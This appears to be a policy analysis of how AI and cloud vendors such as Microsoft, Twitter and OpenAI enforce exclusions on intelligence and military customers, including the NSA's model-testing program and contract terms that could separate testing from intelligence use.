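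The closest precedent for cutting off one intelligence organization within a defense ministry comes from Israel. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On September 25, Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

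An earlier Microsoft investigation had missed the Israeli military's storage of intercepted calls. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and an outside firm's fact-finding. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. That question was narrower than whether the military was storing intercepted calls, which may partly explain why they missed this.

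Microsoft did not look at what the unit had stored, even in its second review. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* quotes Smith as saying that the company does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. Microsoft relied on financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which supported parts of The Guardian's account.

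The amount of data probably made the use easier to detect. The unit had stored as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which reprinted The Guardian's report. At roughly one megabyte a minute, that is enough for about 130 million hours of calls. A vendor can notice use on that scale from its invoices, but it would not notice an NSA analyst who asks a language model 50 questions a day that way.

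Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the calls to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment, so it is not certain where the calls ended up.

Microsoft's action shows that a vendor can stop serving one military unit and keep the rest of the ministry as a customer. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. A Lawfare commentary called the decision a private "kill switch" on a state surveillance program.

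OpenAI would be in a weaker position against its own government than Microsoft was against a foreign ministry. Microsoft was enforcing a rule against mass surveillance of civilians that was already in its standard terms. The Pentagon had tried to drive Anthropic out of military supply chains for holding to two restrictions.

### Twitter and Dataminr

Twitter drew a line more like OpenAI's, because it excluded intelligence agencies as customers. Dataminr, in which Twitter owned a small stake, scanned all public tweets and alerted its clients to breaking news such as terrorist attacks. US intelligence agencies had received the alerts in a trial arranged by In-Q-Tel, a venture capital fund that invests on behalf of the CIA and other agencies. When the trial ended, Twitter told Dataminr not to keep serving the agencies, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2016.

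Twitter knew who Dataminr's customers were, so it did not have to detect anything. It also had strong leverage, because Dataminr's business depended on Twitter's data. That made the exclusion easy to apply to formal customers. The agencies could still read public tweets, though without Dataminr's fast sorting.

The boundary soon became less clear. Twitter described its policy as a ban on selling its data for surveillance, which restricts what the data is used for. Dataminr kept serving other government clients, and in November 2016 the FBI, whose intelligence branch is part of the intelligence community, disclosed plans to buy Dataminr's alerts. Twitter could defend this as news monitoring, but compliance now depended on what the FBI did with the alerts, which Twitter could not easily see.

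### The Pentagon's access to OpenAI models through Microsoft

OpenAI's policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, but the ban did not reach everyone using its models. The Pentagon experimented with them in 2023 through Azure OpenAI, the version Microsoft sells, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, which summarizes a Wired report based on unnamed sources. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year, under Microsoft's own terms, but did not say exactly when the Pentagon got access.

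If Wired's report is right, possibly nobody broke a contract, because OpenAI's policy applied to its own customers and the Pentagon was a customer of Microsoft. Wired's sources included OpenAI employees, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, so some people at the company may have known about the use. The public found out in March 2026, more than two years after OpenAI dropped the ban.

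The same channel now extends to the most secret networks. In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that Azure OpenAI could operate in its Top Secret cloud, for agencies "across the defense and intelligence communities". Phillips's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) reports that by April the government had approved it at every classification level, and that Palantir was among the first companies to use it in the Secret and Top Secret clouds. A year later, Microsoft added GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's newest models, according to its *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026).

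An NSA analyst might therefore be able to use an OpenAI model without an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI promised in March that the NSA would not use "our services", but Microsoft could reasonably regard Azure OpenAI as its own service. These clouds are also air-gapped (cut off from the internet), and Microsoft describes improving their monitoring and safety controls as its own responsibility. No public information suggests that OpenAI's safety stack or cleared engineers cover these clouds.

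There is no public evidence that the NSA uses OpenAI's models this way, and the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft may contain limits that neither company has published. But OpenAI has not said that its exclusion applies to Microsoft's customers. If Palantir builds a product on Azure OpenAI and sells it to an agency, both Microsoft and Palantir stand between OpenAI and the user. Tillipman notes that the terms that matter in such arrangements may be in a private agreement between the companies.

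The three cases differ most in what the vendor knew:

| Case | The rule | Who noticed the use | What the vendor cut off | Whether the work continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | No mass surveillance of civilians | Journalists | Some cloud and AI services to one unit | Probably, since the unit moved its data and reportedly planned to use Amazon |
| Twitter and Dataminr, 2016 | No intelligence agencies as Dataminr customers | Twitter already knew | Dataminr's alerts to those agencies | In part, since tweets stayed public and the FBI later sought the alerts |
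| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2023 | No military use | Journalists, about three years later | Nothing | Yes, through Microsoft, and OpenAI then dropped the rule |

Twitter was the only vendor that enforced its rule without help from the press, and it did so by turning away a known customer. OpenAI could do the same if the NSA applied for an account. In the other two cases, an existing customer, or a customer's customer, did something the vendor wasn't watching for. An NSA team that used the model through Cyber Command or Microsoft would be more like those cases.

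### How long an exclusion could last

OpenAI can lift the exclusion by signing a follow-on agreement with the NSA. Mulligan has said she would want to work with the agency under the right safeguards, but she did not specify them. Without published conditions, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI signed because the agency had met its conditions or because the company had changed its mind.

OpenAI ended its ban on military use without an announcement when it rewrote its usage policy in January 2024. The public learned of the change because The Intercept (2024) noticed it. One expert quoted there thought the new wording avoided the question of military contracts by focusing on weapons. Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance the following year. Anyone could compare these public policies with their previous versions, but an amendment to a classified contract would be much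 harder to spot.

The NSA also has little need to wait. The Department of War has agreements with several other AI companies for its classified networks, and when it announced them it described an architecture meant to prevent "AI vendor lock". According to Defense One, a national security directive from June 2026 told defense and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay and to buy from a range of suppliers. The NSA already uses Anthropic's Mythos. It could also download an open-weight model, whose settings the developer has published, and run it on its own computers, where no vendor could monitor its use.

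If the NSA can do the same analysis with another company's model, OpenAI's refusal may make the agency's surveillance somewhat worse or less convenient but won't stop it. The refusal still keeps OpenAI's employees and products out of the work, which matters to some of those employees. It could have a larger effect if several leading vendors imposed the same limit, but the department's policy of buying from many companies makes that difficult to sustain.

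### Testing a model and using it for intelligence

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Part of the reason was its new job of testing them. Under the June presidential order, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other agencies, which models are "covered frontier models" because of their hacking abilities. The order provides for voluntary early access of up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

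Testing and operational use can involve the same model and even the same staff, but testing produces information about the model itself. A tester gives the model a practice network to see whether it can break in, while an analyst gives it intercepted messages to learn what a foreign government is planning. OpenAI's critics were worried about the analyst's kind of work, and a sensible exclusion would still allow testing.

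Kosiba's remark does not fit neatly into either category. He was speaking about a testing program, but he also described a faster effort to use AI and said people would keep checking that its use complied with surveillance law. DiMolfetta reported that the agency also wants AI for its analysts' everyday work. Defense One notes that Kosiba's comments did not establish that developers had begun providing unreleased models.

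By December the testing looked more extensive than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) emphasized that the program is, on paper, voluntary and creates no licensing requirement, but VandeHei compares the practice to "a secret regulatory regime".

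OpenAI was one of at least three companies that told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about faster-than-expected progress on mathematics that might help break encryption, VandeHei reports. The administration asked the companies to pause that work. OpenAI therefore regularly deals with the agency it has excluded, and that agency may be able to delay its products. This could make it awkward for OpenAI to keep refusing the NSA as a customer, although there is no public sign that the agency has pressured it. Nor do these dealings mean that NSA analysts use OpenAI's models on intercepts.

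Some tests also produce intelligence. The NSA's experiments with Mythos include looking for weaknesses in foreign networks. If the model finds a real flaw in a Chinese network, the agency learns about the model and also gains a possible way into the network. The NSA would probably keep that information after the experiment ended.

A contract could separate permitted testing from excluded use by limiting what the NSA may test the model on. It could allow practice networks and systems that the US government owns, forbid foreign targets and real intercepts, and require the agency to give up access after 30 days. OpenAI could enforce the time limit itself if it kept the model on its own servers. It would probably have to take the NSA's word that the agency was following the limit on targets, because the agency does its most sensitive testing on networks that the company cannot see.
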